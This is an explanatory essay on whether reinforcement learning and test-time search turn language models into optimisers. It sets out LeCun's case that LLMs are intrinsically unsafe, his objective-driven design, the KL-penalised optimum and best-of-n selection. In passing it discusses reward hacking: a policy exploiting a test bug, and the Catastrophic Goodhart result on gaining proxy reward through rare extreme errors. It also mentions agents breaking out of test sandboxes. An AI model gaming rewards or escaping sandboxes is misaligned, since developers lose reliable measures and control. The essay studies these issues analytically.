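# Whether reinforcement learning and test-time search make language models optimise objectives

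## The claim that language models generate without optimising

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text by computing a probability for every word that might come next. Software turns these predictions into a reply by picking one word, adding it to the text and running the network again. Chatbots, coding assistants and the "agents" that operate a computer for a user are all built on such networks. Developers now train the network further by reinforcement learning, which makes outputs more probable if they earned a high score. Many systems also use test-time search, which means generating and comparing several alternatives before choosing an answer.

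Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning and test-time search make a language model an optimiser, roughly a system that produces its outputs because they score well on some objective. The best-known denial comes from Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on deep learning and was chief AI scientist at Meta before he founded AMI Labs. LeCun holds that language models optimise nothing when they answer, and he thinks this makes them less safe. Judging his claim requires knowing fairly exactly what happens when a model writes a sentence.

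### How a language model produces text

The network works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. For each position it gives every token in the vocabulary a probability. The probability of a whole response $y$ to a prompt $x$ is then the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed in view of everything before it:

$$\pi(y\mid x)=\prod_{t=1}^{n}\pi(y_t\mid x,\,y_1,\dots,y_{t-1})$$

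A model that produces text in this way is autoregressive. The approach suits language because the vocabulary is finite. In LeCun and Manyika's *Learning Abstractions* (2026), a conversation published by the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, LeCun remarks that nobody can predict exactly which word comes next, but that a distribution over all the candidates is easy to produce.

Developers train the network to produce these probabilities by having it predict each next token in a very large body of text. The loss for each prediction is minus the logarithm of the probability the network gave to the token that actually came next, so a probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69 and a probability of 0.01 gives a loss of 4.6. An algorithm then shifts the network's weights (its adjustable numbers) slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this an enormous number of times. Training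 therefore has an objective even before any reinforcement learning, but that objective is used to adjust the weights and plays no part when the finished model answers questions.

The weights stay fixed while a language model generates text. A small program called a sampler draws one token at random according to the network's probabilities and appends it, and the network then computes the next distribution. For example, if the network gives "Canberra" a probability of 0.8 and "Sydney" 0.15 after "The capital of Australia is", the sampler will write "Sydney" 15% of the time, and the model will continue from there. Raising a setting called temperature makes the sampler more likely to draw less probable tokens, and at temperature zero it always takes the most probable one.

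Even at temperature zero, the procedure does not always find the most probable response. Suppose the first token can be A, with probability 0.6, or B, with probability 0.4, and the best continuation has probability 0.4 after A and 0.9 after B. The sampler picks A, so its response has probability at most 0.24, while the best response starting with B has probability 0.36. LeCun builds on the fact that the procedure never compares whole responses.

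### Rewards and KL divergence

In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. For a language model, the situation is the text so far and the action is the next token, so the model is the policy. A reward is a number that measures how good a response was. It can come from a person, from a reward model (a second network that developers train to score responses as people would) or from a verifier (a program or model that checks whether a response is correct).

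LeCun describes the process to Manyika in similar terms. The model produces many outputs and people rate them, which is reinforcement learning from human feedback. If the outputs are programs or mathematical proofs, a computer can run or check them instead. Training then adjusts the parameters to make good outputs more likely and bad ones less likely. In a typical case, the model writes eight solutions to a problem, the verifier finds three correct, and the algorithm raises the probability of the tokens in those three and lowers it for the other five. This is outcome-based reinforcement learning because the reward depends only on the result, so a pointless step in a correct solution gets the same credit as the step that solved the problem.

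Training on a reward moves the model away from where it started, and researchers need a way to say how far. They call the starting point the reference model and usually measure the distance by the KL divergence:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})=\sum_{y}\pi(y\mid x)\,\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

The divergence is zero if the two models give every response the same probability, and it grows as the trained model favours responses that are unlikely under the reference model. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. If the reference model answers a question "yes" or "no" with equal probability and the trained model answers "yes" nine times in ten, the divergence is about 0.37 nats. If the trained model always answers "yes", it is 0.69 nats. Developers often maximise the expected reward minus some multiple of the divergence, which penalises the model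 for drifting from the reference model.

### LeCun's argument

LeCun has not numbered his steps, but what he has said between 2024 and 2026 comes to two premises and a conclusion:

1. Language models do not obtain their outputs by optimising an objective.
2. Only a system that does obtain its outputs in this way, under constraints that stand for safety, is safe by construction.
3. So language models are intrinsically unsafe.

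LeCun states the first premise most explicitly in LeCun and Manyika. He explains that classical AI treated a problem as a search, with one component that looks for candidate solutions and another that checks whether they are any good. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon built their General Problem Solver on this idea in the 1950s, but researchers then found that most interesting searches are intractable. The number of possible routes through a set of cities, for example, grows far faster than the number of cities. LeCun still thinks the idea is indispensable, and he says language models lack it: "There is no optimization procedure; there's no search in a search space."

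An obvious reply is that current models reason at length before they answer, writing out intermediate steps in ordinary text (a chain of thought) and trying things along the way. In an interview with Gamble, in *AI for the Real World*, LeCun says that models have no ability "to really search for an answer" and that chain of thought is a "very, very inefficient" way of coercing a predictor into something near reasoning. The slides from his Harvard lecture, *Objective-Driven AI* (2024), help explain why he thinks of it as a workaround. One of his complaints there is that an autoregressive model performs a constant number of computational steps between input and output, however hard the question. Writing more tokens adds steps, but it does not add a component that checks candidate answers, unless the model has learned to do the checking in the text itself.

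LeCun allows two exceptions. He tells Gamble that language models work well in coding and mathematics, because reasoning in those fields is more or less the manipulation of symbols. He also grants to Manyika that some systems search by generating many candidate sequences, having a separate network rate them and keeping the best. But he says these systems are "no longer pure LLMs" and calls their search "very primitive", and it also has to prune a tree of possibilities that grows exponentially. He would rather have the search take place in an abstract continuous representation than among strings of tokens. The first premise is therefore a claim about the bare autoregressive model, not about everything that companies now sell as language models.

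In the Harvard slides, the second premise is a requirement that future systems be controllable and safe "By design, not by fine-tuning." Fine-tuning means further training of a finished model on examples or ratings of good behaviour. In a Paris talk transcribed in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, LeCun adds that language models depend on fine-tuning. A passage about wrong answers in LeCun and Manyika best explains why he distrusts it. Experts can supply good answers to common questions, but the possible questions are infinite, and training always misses a long tail of them. On those questions, a system that looked brilliant suddenly looks stupid. The same reasoning applies to safety, since a model that has learned to refuse a thousand dangerous requests may still comply with one phrased in a way nobody tried.

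The slides also contain a more mathematical argument, which is weaker. Let $e$ be the probability that any one token takes the answer outside the set of correct answers. Then

$$P(\text{correct})=(1-e)^n$$

for an answer of $n$ tokens. With $e$ at one per cent, an answer of 100 tokens is right 37% of the time and an answer of 500 tokens less than 1% of the time. LeCun concluded in 2024 that the problem was "not fixable (without a major redesign)". But the formula holds only if the risk is the same at every token and no later token can repair an earlier mistake. A model that writes a wrong line in a calculation, then spots it and corrects it, breaks the second condition. For a solution of 10,000 tokens to come out right half the time, $e$ would have to be about 0.00007. Since models now do solve hard problems with reasoning of that length, either their error rate per token is minute or, more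 plausibly, errors are often recoverable. The long tail of untested prompts is the better ground for worry.

The bluntest statement of the conclusion is "LLMs Are Intrinsically Unsafe", a chapter heading from the podcast Unsupervised Learning's *Ep 86* (May 2026). The heading is the show's wording for what LeCun believes. Lifeboat Foundation's *Yann LeCun on What Comes After LLMs* reposted the chapter list.

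The two premises show only that a language model is not safe *by construction*. It might still be safe for some other reason, such as very thorough training. To conclude that language models are "intrinsically unsafe", LeCun needs a further premise, that training can never make them safe enough, and he has not held to it consistently. He told journalists in Seoul on 12 October 2026 that language models too can be fine-tuned not to give dangerous answers, according to 박 (2026) in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*, an article on a Korean news site. Nor does he think that current systems threaten humanity. He told Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, that agents that recently broke out of their test environments were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do" in badly designed sandboxes. He seems to use "unsafe" to mean something like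 "without a guarantee".

LeCun also makes a point about danger that is separate from his point about search. In a lecture covered by Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026), he complained that almost none of today's agents can predict the outcome of their actions, and that acting without such predictions "might be dangerous". A system that drafts fifty emails and sends the one a reward model scores highest has searched, but it may still be unable to predict what the recipient will do. A system could also predict the outcome of an action accurately and take it anyway, if it has no step at which the prediction counts against the action. LeCun's own design attempts to provide both search and prediction.

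### Objective-driven AI

He calls the design objective-driven AI. The Harvard slides present it as a set of modules that each decision passes through.

A perception module first combines sensor data with relevant memories to form an abstract representation of the current state of the world, $s_0$. An actor module then proposes a sequence of imagined actions, and the world model predicts the state that each would lead to, one step at a time. LeCun defined a world model at Brown University as a model that predicts the next state from the current state and an imagined action.

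Two kinds of cost then apply to the predicted states. The task cost measures how far the final state is from the goal. The guardrail costs apply to every state along the way, and the slides describe them as "Immutable objective terms that ensure safety". The actor changes the imagined actions until the total is as low as it can get it, and only then does the system act. LeCun draws this as a diagram; as a formula it amounts to

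$$\min_{a_0,\dots,a_{T-1}}\;\Big[\,C(s_T)+\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{k}G_k(s_t)\Big]\qquad\text{with}\quad s_{t+1}=f(s_t,a_t)$$

where $f$ is the world model, $C$ the task cost and each $G_k$ a guardrail cost.

A hospital robot delivering a tray could go straight through a group of visitors, take a detour along an empty corridor, or stay where it is. Suppose the direct route has a task cost of 0 and a guardrail cost of 10, the detour has 2 and 0, and staying put has 8 and 0. The totals are 10, 2 and 8, so the robot takes the detour. It needs no specific training on crowded corridors. As long as its world model predicts a collision and the guardrail assigns that collision a cost, minimising the total steers the robot away from it in new buildings as well as familiar ones, which is the supposed benefit of "by design".

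The guarantee also depends on the size of the guardrail cost. If it had been 1 instead of 10, the robot would have gone through the visitors. A guardrail that is one term in a sum can be outweighed by other terms, whereas a hard constraint would rule out the route regardless of the other costs. Calling the guardrails immutable means only that nobody may change them later. All the costs are also computed on *predicted* states, so a collision that the world model fails to predict adds nothing to the total. A separate and older objection is that it may not be possible to write guardrails that capture safety.

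LeCun notes that the planning scheme is identical to an existing method, model predictive control, in which a controller repeatedly plans ahead with a model of the process it controls. He lists standard techniques for the minimisation, from gradient methods to tree search. Where the world is not fully predictable, extra variables represent the possible outcomes, and the system can plan for the average case or the worst. For long tasks he wants several levels of world model. In his example, a trip from his office at New York University to Paris, the top level minimises the distance to Paris and arrives at "get to the airport", which becomes the goal of the level below. That level arrives at "find a taxi", and so on down to leaving the chair, with guardrails at each level.

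The world model is the unsolved part. LeCun tells Gamble that he has worked on learning one from real-world data for more than 15 years, and that the first ten were essentially a failure because he was trying to predict video pixel by pixel. His current approach predicts in an abstract representation that leaves out unpredictable detail. His company, AMI Labs, has raised over $1 billion to develop it, according to Brown University. LeCun is therefore comparing a technology already in use with one that his company hopes to sell.

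Reinforcement learning has a very small place in LeCun's design. In his lecture slides, he recommends abandoning it in favour of model predictive control and using it only when a plan did not lead to the predicted outcome, to correct the world model or the critic (the module that estimates future costs). In December 2025, on *EP20* of the podcast The Information Bottleneck, he named "new tweaks on RL" among the things that will never lead to superintelligence. So he does not think companies are moving towards his design when they apply reinforcement learning to language models, even though it attaches an objective to them.

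Another tradition in AI safety sees optimisation as the source of the danger, because a system that pursues an objective hard may do harm to achieve it. Yoshua Bengio told Rob Wiblin in an interview that he had long presented his own proposal in terms of predictors that are not agents and have no hidden goals, though he now thinks he could have explained it better.

### Four meanings of "optimises"

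LeCun, then, thinks optimising makes a system safer, whereas researchers in the other tradition think it makes a predictor less safe. The disagreement is partly real, but it also arises because people use "optimise" to mean at least four different things.

A model is *trained on an objective* if training adjusted its weights to raise a score. It may still generate text without pursuing that score, just as a baker who adjusted her recipe each week according to what sold may now bake from memory without thinking about sales. Every language model is an optimiser in the sense of being trained on an objective, even without reinforcement learning, because next-token training lowers a loss.

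A model is *optimal for an objective* if its output distribution maximises some stated score. For example, a footballer might, purely from habit, shoot six penalties in ten to the left and four to the right, and this might happen to be the mix that scores most often against the goalkeepers he meets. Calling his shooting optimal describes the pattern of his shots, not how he decides on each one, so he need not have calculated anything.

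A system *selects by an objective* if at run time something scores candidate outputs and keeps the best. For example, a photographer takes forty pictures of a family and prints the one in which the most people have their eyes open. The optimising happens when the photographer chooses a picture, and the camera works as it would if only one were taken. Drawing many responses from a language model and keeping the one with the highest reward works the same way.

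Finally, a model may *aim at an objective*, meaning that the network itself represents a goal and chooses outputs because they serve it. For example, a commuter who wants to be at work by nine takes the bus when she finds the station closed. People attribute goals because of this kind of behaviour, where someone changes the means to reach the same end.

None of these guarantees the others. The baker's recipe may be far from the best possible, and a photographer can select carefully among pictures from a camera that nobody tuned. A network could also come to aim at something other than the score its developers trained it on.

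LeCun's first premise is that language models do not use an objective to select their outputs. His phrase "no search in a search space" describes what happens at run time, and it is correct for a bare autoregressive model with a sampler. He does not deny that the models are trained on an objective, and he describes that training himself. His premise leaves open whether they are optimal for an objective, because the footballer example shows that a procedure can follow the best possible mix without searching.

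LeCun doubts that language models aim at an objective. His slides state that they cannot plan their answers, and he tells Gamble that they are "completely incapable" of predicting the consequences of their actions. But the way the sampler works is not evidence for this. The sampler only determines that tokens leave the network one at a time and cannot be revised. A chess player also makes one move at a time and cannot take it back, but can still plan ahead. Researchers have to find out by experiment what computation inside the network leads to a given token, and whether it involves anything like weighing alternatives against a goal.

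Once a developer adds a verifier and keeps only the outputs that pass, the first premise is false for the system as a whole. LeCun more or less concedes this when he calls such systems no longer pure. Adding a verifier does not necessarily make the system safe by his standard, however. A verifier that checks whether a program passes its tests corresponds to the task cost in his design, but it has no equivalent of the guardrails.

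## Theory: what reinforcement learning makes a model optimal for

A language model can sample responses from the best possible distribution for some score without comparing whole responses. For reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, a short calculation gives that distribution exactly.

### The objective and its optimum

Developers who penalise divergence from the reference model maximise

$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

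Here $r(x,y)$ is the reward for response $y$ to prompt $x$, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the objective penalises divergence. At $\beta=0.25$, one more nat of divergence improves the objective only if it raises the average reward by more than 0.25.

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, point out that without the penalty, a model that maximises expected reward puts all its probability on the highest-scoring response. This would happen even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly, because putting probability on any other response lowers the expected reward. They cite work on translation, summarisation and story generation in which maximising reward made the text less fluent and less varied.

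With the penalty, the optimum is the tilted distribution. To construct it, multiply the reference probability of each response by the exponential of its reward divided by $\beta$, then divide by the total so that the probabilities sum to one:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta},\qquad Z(x)=\sum_{y}\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The proof takes a few lines, and *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) contains a compact version. Write the objective as a single sum over responses, then replace $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,e^{r/\beta}$ by $Z\pi^*$, which is the same thing by definition:

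$$J(\pi)=-\beta\sum_y \pi(y\mid x)\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}=\beta\log Z(x)-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

The term $\beta\log Z$ is the same for every model. The divergence is never negative and is zero only if $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$, so the tilted distribution $\pi^*$ is the only maximum. Tan and Hong (2025), in *A Theoretical Lens for RL-Tuned Language Models via Energy-Based Models*, stress that this follows from the objective alone, whichever training algorithm a developer uses.

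Suppose a model can give three answers to a question, which a reward model scores 0, 1 and 2.

| Answer | Reward | Reference model | Optimum at β = 1 | Optimum at β = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor | 0 | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.004 |
| Adequate | 1 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.08 |
| Excellent | 2 | 0.05 | 0.21 | 0.91 |

At $\beta=1$, the exponentials are 1, 2.72 and 7.39, so the three products are 0.70, 0.68 and 0.37. Dividing them by their sum, 1.75, gives the fourth column. The average reward rises from 0.35 to 0.81, and the KL divergence from the untrained model is 0.25 nats. At $\beta=0.25$, the average reward rises to 1.91 and the divergence to 2.5 nats. A model that always gave the excellent answer would have an average reward of 2 and a divergence of 3.0 nats, so at $\beta=1$ it would score lower on the KL-penalised objective than the untrained model.

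"Optimal" therefore means something weaker here than in ordinary speech. At $\beta=1$, the optimal model gives the worst answer 40% of the time. Only differences in reward between answers matter. Each extra point multiplies the odds of one answer against another by $e^{1/\beta}$, which is 2.7 at $\beta=1$ and 55 at $\beta=0.25$. If the reference model gives an answer zero probability, the optimal model does too, however high the reward.

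### Updating on evidence, or minimising an energy

Korbak and colleagues read the formula as Bayes' rule, which multiplies a prior probability by the likelihood of some evidence and normalises the result to give a posterior probability. In this reading, the reference model is the prior and $e^{r/\beta}$ is the likelihood. A likelihood cannot exceed one, but subtracting the same constant from every reward does not change the posterior, so the three rewards can be shifted to −2, −1 and 0. At $\beta=1$, the likelihoods are then 0.14, 0.37 and 1.

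Imagine an examiner who accepts each kind of answer with those probabilities. If the reference model writes many answers and the examiner throws out the rejects, the remaining pile has 40% poor, 39% adequate and 21% excellent answers. Rejection sampling thus produces the optimum of reinforcement learning without training anything, though the examiner keeps only 24% of the answers at $\beta=1$ and 5% at $\beta=0.25$. (Best-of-n selection gives a related but different distribution.)

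On this reading, a trained model looks like a predictor that has also learned that the response it is about to write is good. But "maximises reward minus a penalty" and "updates on the evidence of the reward" describe exactly the same probabilities, so deciding which better describes the network requires evidence beyond the formula.

Korbak and colleagues think one description is better. They argue that maximising reward without a KL divergence penalty ruins language models, while methods other than reinforcement learning that minimise a divergence work well, so the divergence must explain the success. The first half of that argument is less convincing now that developers train capable reasoning models with a very small KL penalty or none. A weaker form of it may still hold, because proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard algorithm, already has a term that limits how far each training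 step moves the model, as *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) notes.

The other reading is more awkward for LeCun. An energy-based model gives every complete output a number called its energy, with low energy for good outputs, and makes the probability of an output proportional to $e^{-\text{energy}}$. Blondel, Sander and colleagues (2025), in *Autoregressive Language Models are Secretly Energy-Based Models*, who trace the idea partly to LeCun's own work in the 2000s, point out that the tilted distribution has this form. Its energy is

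$$E(x,y)=-\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}-\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)$$

so a response has low energy if it earns a high reward and is the kind of thing the reference model would write. LeCun's objective-driven design also scores whole outcomes by a cost. His planner looks for the single cheapest plan, however, whereas a language model at the optimum draws at random and merely favours cheap responses. As $\beta$ shrinks towards zero, the two come together.

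Nobody can use this energy directly to write text, because $Z$ is a sum over all possible responses, and there are about $10^{470}$ responses of 100 tokens with a vocabulary of 50,000. Blondel and colleagues therefore describe reinforcement learning as distillation, in which training makes an autoregressive model imitate an energy-based one. *Autoregressive Modeling with Lookahead Attention* (2023) calls such distillation "compiling system 2 into system 1", using psychologists' terms for deliberate and automatic thinking.

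### Looking ahead one token at a time

In the earlier two-token example, the first token was A with probability 0.6 or B with probability 0.4, and the best continuation had probability 0.4 after A and 0.9 after B. A sampler at temperature zero picked A.

Now suppose a verifier gives a reward of 1 to a response with the best continuation and 0 to any other, and take $\beta=0.25$, so that success multiplies a response's weight by $e^4$, about 54.6. Adding up the weights of everything that can follow each first token gives

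$$\text{A: }\;0.6\times(0.6+0.4\times 54.6)\approx 13.5\qquad\qquad \text{B: }\;0.4\times(0.1+0.9\times 54.6)\approx 19.7$$

After normalising, A has probability 0.41 and B has 0.59, so the same sampler now picks B. It still selects one token at a time without evaluating what might follow, but B's probability already reflects how well responses beginning with B tend to turn out.

The general rule has the same shape. Define the soft value of a piece of text as

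$$V(x,y_{\le t})=\beta\log\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{ref}}\big[e^{r(x,y)/\beta}\;\big|\;y_{\le t}\big]$$

where the expectation runs over the ways in which the reference model might finish it. The value lies between the average reward of those endings and the best one. In the example it is 0.78 after A and 0.97 after B. When the reward comes only at the end, the optimal probability of the next token is proportional to its reference probability times $e^{V/\beta}$, with $V$ computed after adding the token. This is a version of the Bellman equation, which reinforcement learning researchers use to express the worth of an action through the worth of the situation it leads to. Blondel and colleagues show that for language models it follows from the chain rule of probability, which is the product formula for a response in the previous section.

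So a model that emits tokens one at a time can still plan. Blondel and colleagues argue that the same is true of ordinary next-token training, because a model that fully minimised its training loss would take account of everything that might follow each token it predicts. For example, nobody could perfectly predict a chess master's next move without somehow allowing for what the master is planning.

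A real network may not contain such values. The computation needed to derive them exactly from a reward grows exponentially with the length of the response, and Blondel and colleagues concede that the network has to approximate them from the preceding text alone. In *Thinking into the Future*, Noci, Bachmann and colleagues share LeCun's objection that the model uses the same amount of computation for every token, however hard, and add that it has to commit to one choice at each step. A network can also assign the right probability to B because B led to reward in training, without computing at that moment what B leads to.

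### The triviality objection

There is a cheap way to make any model optimal. Take whatever model $\pi$ one likes and define the reward as

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

Substituting this into the formula for the tilted distribution cancels the reference model and leaves $\pi$. For example, a botched training run could produce a model that gives the poor answer 98% of the time and each of the others 1%. At $\beta=1$, that model is optimal for a reward of 0.34 for the poor answer, −3.22 for the adequate one and −1.61 for the excellent one. Blondel and colleagues give a general, easily computed way to recover such a reward from any autoregressive model.

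Even a model with random weights is optimal for some reward, so the claim that reinforcement learning turns language models into optimisers would be empty if it meant only that. Korbak and colleagues make a related complaint when they call the label "reinforcement learning" "just a redescription" that is correct under a particular choice of reward.

The claim is testable if someone chose the objective without looking at the finished model. If a programmer writes a set of tests before training starts, for example, the formula makes predictions that can turn out false. With $\beta=0.25$, the probability of a response that passes the tests, divided by that of one that fails, should be about 55 times as high as in the reference model, and researchers can measure whether it is. If they trained again with different tests, the probabilities should shift to match. The reward built from the model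 itself can't be tested this way, because it is calculated from the probabilities it is supposed to explain.

Another sign that an objective helps explain a model's behaviour is that it is much shorter than a description of the behaviour it predicts. A program that checks whether a number is the right answer may take ten lines, whereas writing down the log-ratio for every possible response takes about as much information as the two models themselves. How much an objective explains is a matter of degree, and so is optimality. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$ measures how far a model falls short of the optimum for a stated reward.

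### Rewards for correct outcomes

Companies that train reasoning models typically use a verifier that gives 1 for a correct result and 0 for a wrong one. The optimum is then very simple. If the reference model solves a problem with probability $p$, the tilted distribution solves it with probability

$$p^*=\frac{p\,e^{1/\beta}}{p\,e^{1/\beta}+1-p}$$

A success rate of 20% becomes 40% at $\beta=1$ and 93% at $\beta=0.25$. The relative probabilities of correct responses stay the same, so a correct elegant proof that was ten times rarer than a correct clumsy one is still ten times rarer. Tan and Hong show that, if training follows a particular idealised path, the remaining distance to the optimum depends only on the current and target success rates.

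In this kind of training, developers often make the KL penalty very weak or leave it out. This is understandable because a program that runs tests is harder to fool than a reward model. Pan, Liang and Lin (2026), in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, note that a reward model has to extrapolate once training has led the language model to produce kinds of text that were absent from the reward model's training data.

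Without the penalty, however, every model that always answers correctly is optimal, whether it varies its solutions or gives the same one every time. As the penalty shrinks towards zero, the optimum remains unique and approaches the reference model with the wrong answers filtered out. With no penalty, the outcome depends on the algorithm and on where training started. Pan and colleagues list a collapse in diversity among the known drawbacks of training with verifiable rewards.

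One widely used algorithm is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). For each problem the model writes a group of responses, and the algorithm scores each one against the rest of its group:

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

This number is the advantage of response $i$, and its sign determines whether the algorithm raises or lowers the probability of that response's tokens. In the earlier example of three correct responses out of eight, each correct one has an advantage of 1.29 and each wrong one has −0.77. If only one of the eight is correct, its advantage is 2.65, so the algorithm reinforces a rare success more strongly than a common one. If all eight are correct or all eight are wrong, the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

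Dividing by the standard deviation slightly changes the objective, so it is only roughly right to say that the model was trained to maximise accuracy. For a problem with success rate $p$, the standard deviation of a 0/1 reward is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. With large groups, and leaving aside the algorithm's other terms, the updates therefore follow the gradient of $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$, whose slope is $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, rather than that of $p$. Both functions are highest at $p=1$, so a model that could solve every problem would reach the same optimum with either. A model with limited capacity would reach a different optimum, because the arcsine gives extra weight to problems that the model almost always fails or almost always solves.

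Outcome rewards also carry little information. Jelassi, Kwun and colleagues (2026) argue in *Energy-Based Fine-Tuning* that verifiers give only one number per response and that training with them harms calibration, the match between a model's confidence and how often it is right.

### When the KL penalty fails

A reward is usually a proxy for what its designers want, and many of them hope that the KL penalty will keep the model close enough to its original behaviour for the proxy to stay reliable. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that the penalty can fail completely. (Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target.) The proof splits the proxy reward into true quality plus an error, and whether the penalty fails depends on how often very large errors occur.

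An error is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding $t$ falls more slowly than any exponential. Suppose the reference model writes a response with an error above $t$ with probability $1/t^2$. That is one response in a million when $t$ is 1,000. A new policy that writes such responses 1% of the time, and otherwise behaves like the reference model, gains at least 10 points of average reward with a divergence of only 0.08 nats. When $t$ is a million, writing such responses once in 100,000 times is enough to gain the same 10 points, and the divergence is about 0.00015 nats. A policy can therefore reach any average reward with almost no divergence by producing rarer, larger errors. Its true quality hardly changes, because it still behaves like the reference model nearly all the time.

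The trick fails if large errors are exponentially rare. With a probability of $e^{-t}$ instead of $1/t^2$, gaining those 10 points takes about 10 nats, however far into the tail the policy goes. Kwa and colleagues prove that if quality and error are independent and light-tailed, and quality has no upper limit, then relaxing the penalty makes the optimal model's true quality rise without limit.

The tilted distribution has the same problem. For a heavy-tailed reward, the total $Z$ is infinite at every $\beta$, so the objective has no maximum and the formula does not define a distribution. This cannot happen to a real model, which can write only finitely many different responses, but a reward may behave like a heavy-tailed one over the range that matters.

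Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in the scores of two open reward models and mostly did not find them. Starling 7B-alpha's scores for text written by a chat model were close to a normal distribution, which is light-tailed, but the results for random tokens were ambiguous. Kwa and colleagues also used an optimisation method to search for strings with unusually high scores. A policy that used the best of these strings 1% of the time would have gained two or three hundredths of a point of reward, at a KL divergence of 13 nats. The usual objective therefore does not rule out the catastrophe, but there is little sign that it happened with these models. The reassuring theorem may also not apply in practice, because it assumes that errors are independent of quality, which Kwa and colleagues think is probably false.

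Bounded rewards prevent this particular failure. A verifier whose maximum reward is 1 cannot make an error of a million, though it can still reward the wrong thing. Suppose 1% of the reference model's programs solve a task correctly and 0.1% pass the tests by exploiting a bug in them. The tilted distribution multiplies both shares by the same factor, so correct solutions still outnumber exploits ten to one. If the developer drops the KL penalty, a model that only exploits the bug is as optimal as one that always solves the task correctly.

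### The optimum and the trained model

All these results describe where training would end if it succeeded completely. Korbak and colleagues separate defining a target distribution from approximating it, and either can go wrong on its own. A given network may not even be able to represent the target.

Blondel and colleagues prove that a large enough network can get arbitrarily close to the target, but their guarantee is loose for long responses. If the network's score for every token is within 0.01 of the ideal, the divergence from the target is guaranteed only to be below $0.02\,T$ nats for responses of up to $T$ tokens. That bound is 20 nats for 1,000 tokens, whereas always giving the excellent answer in the three-answer example involved a divergence of just 3 nats. The proof also shows that suitable weights exist, but doesn't show that training will find them.

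Training does reach the target in very small cases. In *Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Energy-Based Sequential Models*, Parshakova, Andreoli and Dymetman (2019) adapted a reinforcement learning method to aim for a whole distribution instead of the highest reward. They tested it on strings of 30 binary digits that had to contain a certain pattern, and the resulting autoregressive models matched their energy-based targets almost perfectly. Blondel and colleagues confirmed their own theory on tiny synthetic languages, which they chose so that they could compute $Z$ exactly.

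Real training runs are much further from such conditions. They end when the developer stops them, and according to *Conditioning Predictive Models*, an explicit KL penalty often makes little difference compared with stopping once the divergence reaches some threshold. The model also learns only from responses it writes. Suppose a brilliant answer has a reference probability of one in a million and a reward of 10, every other answer has a reward of 0, and $\beta$ is 0.5. The optimal model would give the brilliant answer 99.8% of the time, but a developer who draws 10,000 responses from the reference model has only about a 1% chance of seeing it.

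## Theory: what best-of-n selection and tree search optimise

A developer who has a reward can use it without training anything, by scoring responses while the model answers. Best-of-n selection is the simplest way:

1. Draw $n$ responses to the prompt independently from the reference model.
2. Score each one with a reward model or verifier.
3. Return the response with the highest score and discard the others.

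The weights don't change, and the same token-by-token sampler produces each response. Only the second and third steps involve an objective.

### What comes out of best-of-n

Let $F(y)$ be the probability that a single draw scores no higher than response $y$, and $F^-(y)$ the probability that it scores strictly lower. If no two responses have the same score, best-of-n returns $y$ with probability

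$$\pi^{(n)}(y\mid x)=F(y)^n-F^-(y)^n$$

The first term is the probability that none of the $n$ draws scores higher than $y$, and the second subtracts the probability that every draw scores lower. For the three answers with reference probabilities 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05, best-of-4 selects the adequate answer with probability $0.95^4-0.70^4=0.57$.

| | n = 1 | n = 4 | n = 16 | n = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
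| Poor (reward 0) | 0.70 | 0.24 | 0.003 | under 0.001 |
| Adequate (reward 1) | 0.25 | 0.57 | 0.44 | 0.04 |
| Excellent (reward 2) | 0.05 | 0.19 | 0.56 | 0.96 |
| Average reward | 0.35 | 0.95 | 1.56 | 1.96 |
| KL divergence (nats) | 0 | 0.46 | 1.58 | 2.78 |
| log n − (n−1)/n | 0 | 0.64 | 1.84 | 3.17 |

Best-of-n uses only the order of the scores. If the excellent answer earned 200 points instead of 2, the best-of-n probabilities in the table would stay the same, whereas the tilted distribution at $\beta=1$ would put almost all its probability on that answer. Best-of-n also cannot make any response more than $n$ times as likely, because a response must be among the $n$ draws to be selected. This limit holds even when scores are heavy-tailed, which can make a KL penalty ineffective in reinforcement learning.

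The last row of the table is a formula that many papers have used for the KL divergence. It comes from assuming that each individual response is very improbable. Best-of-n then multiplies the probability of a response by $n\,u^{n-1}$, where $u$ is the share of reference responses that score lower, and averaging the logarithm of this factor over the winners gives

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi^{(n)}\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\;\le\;\log n-\frac{n-1}{n}$$

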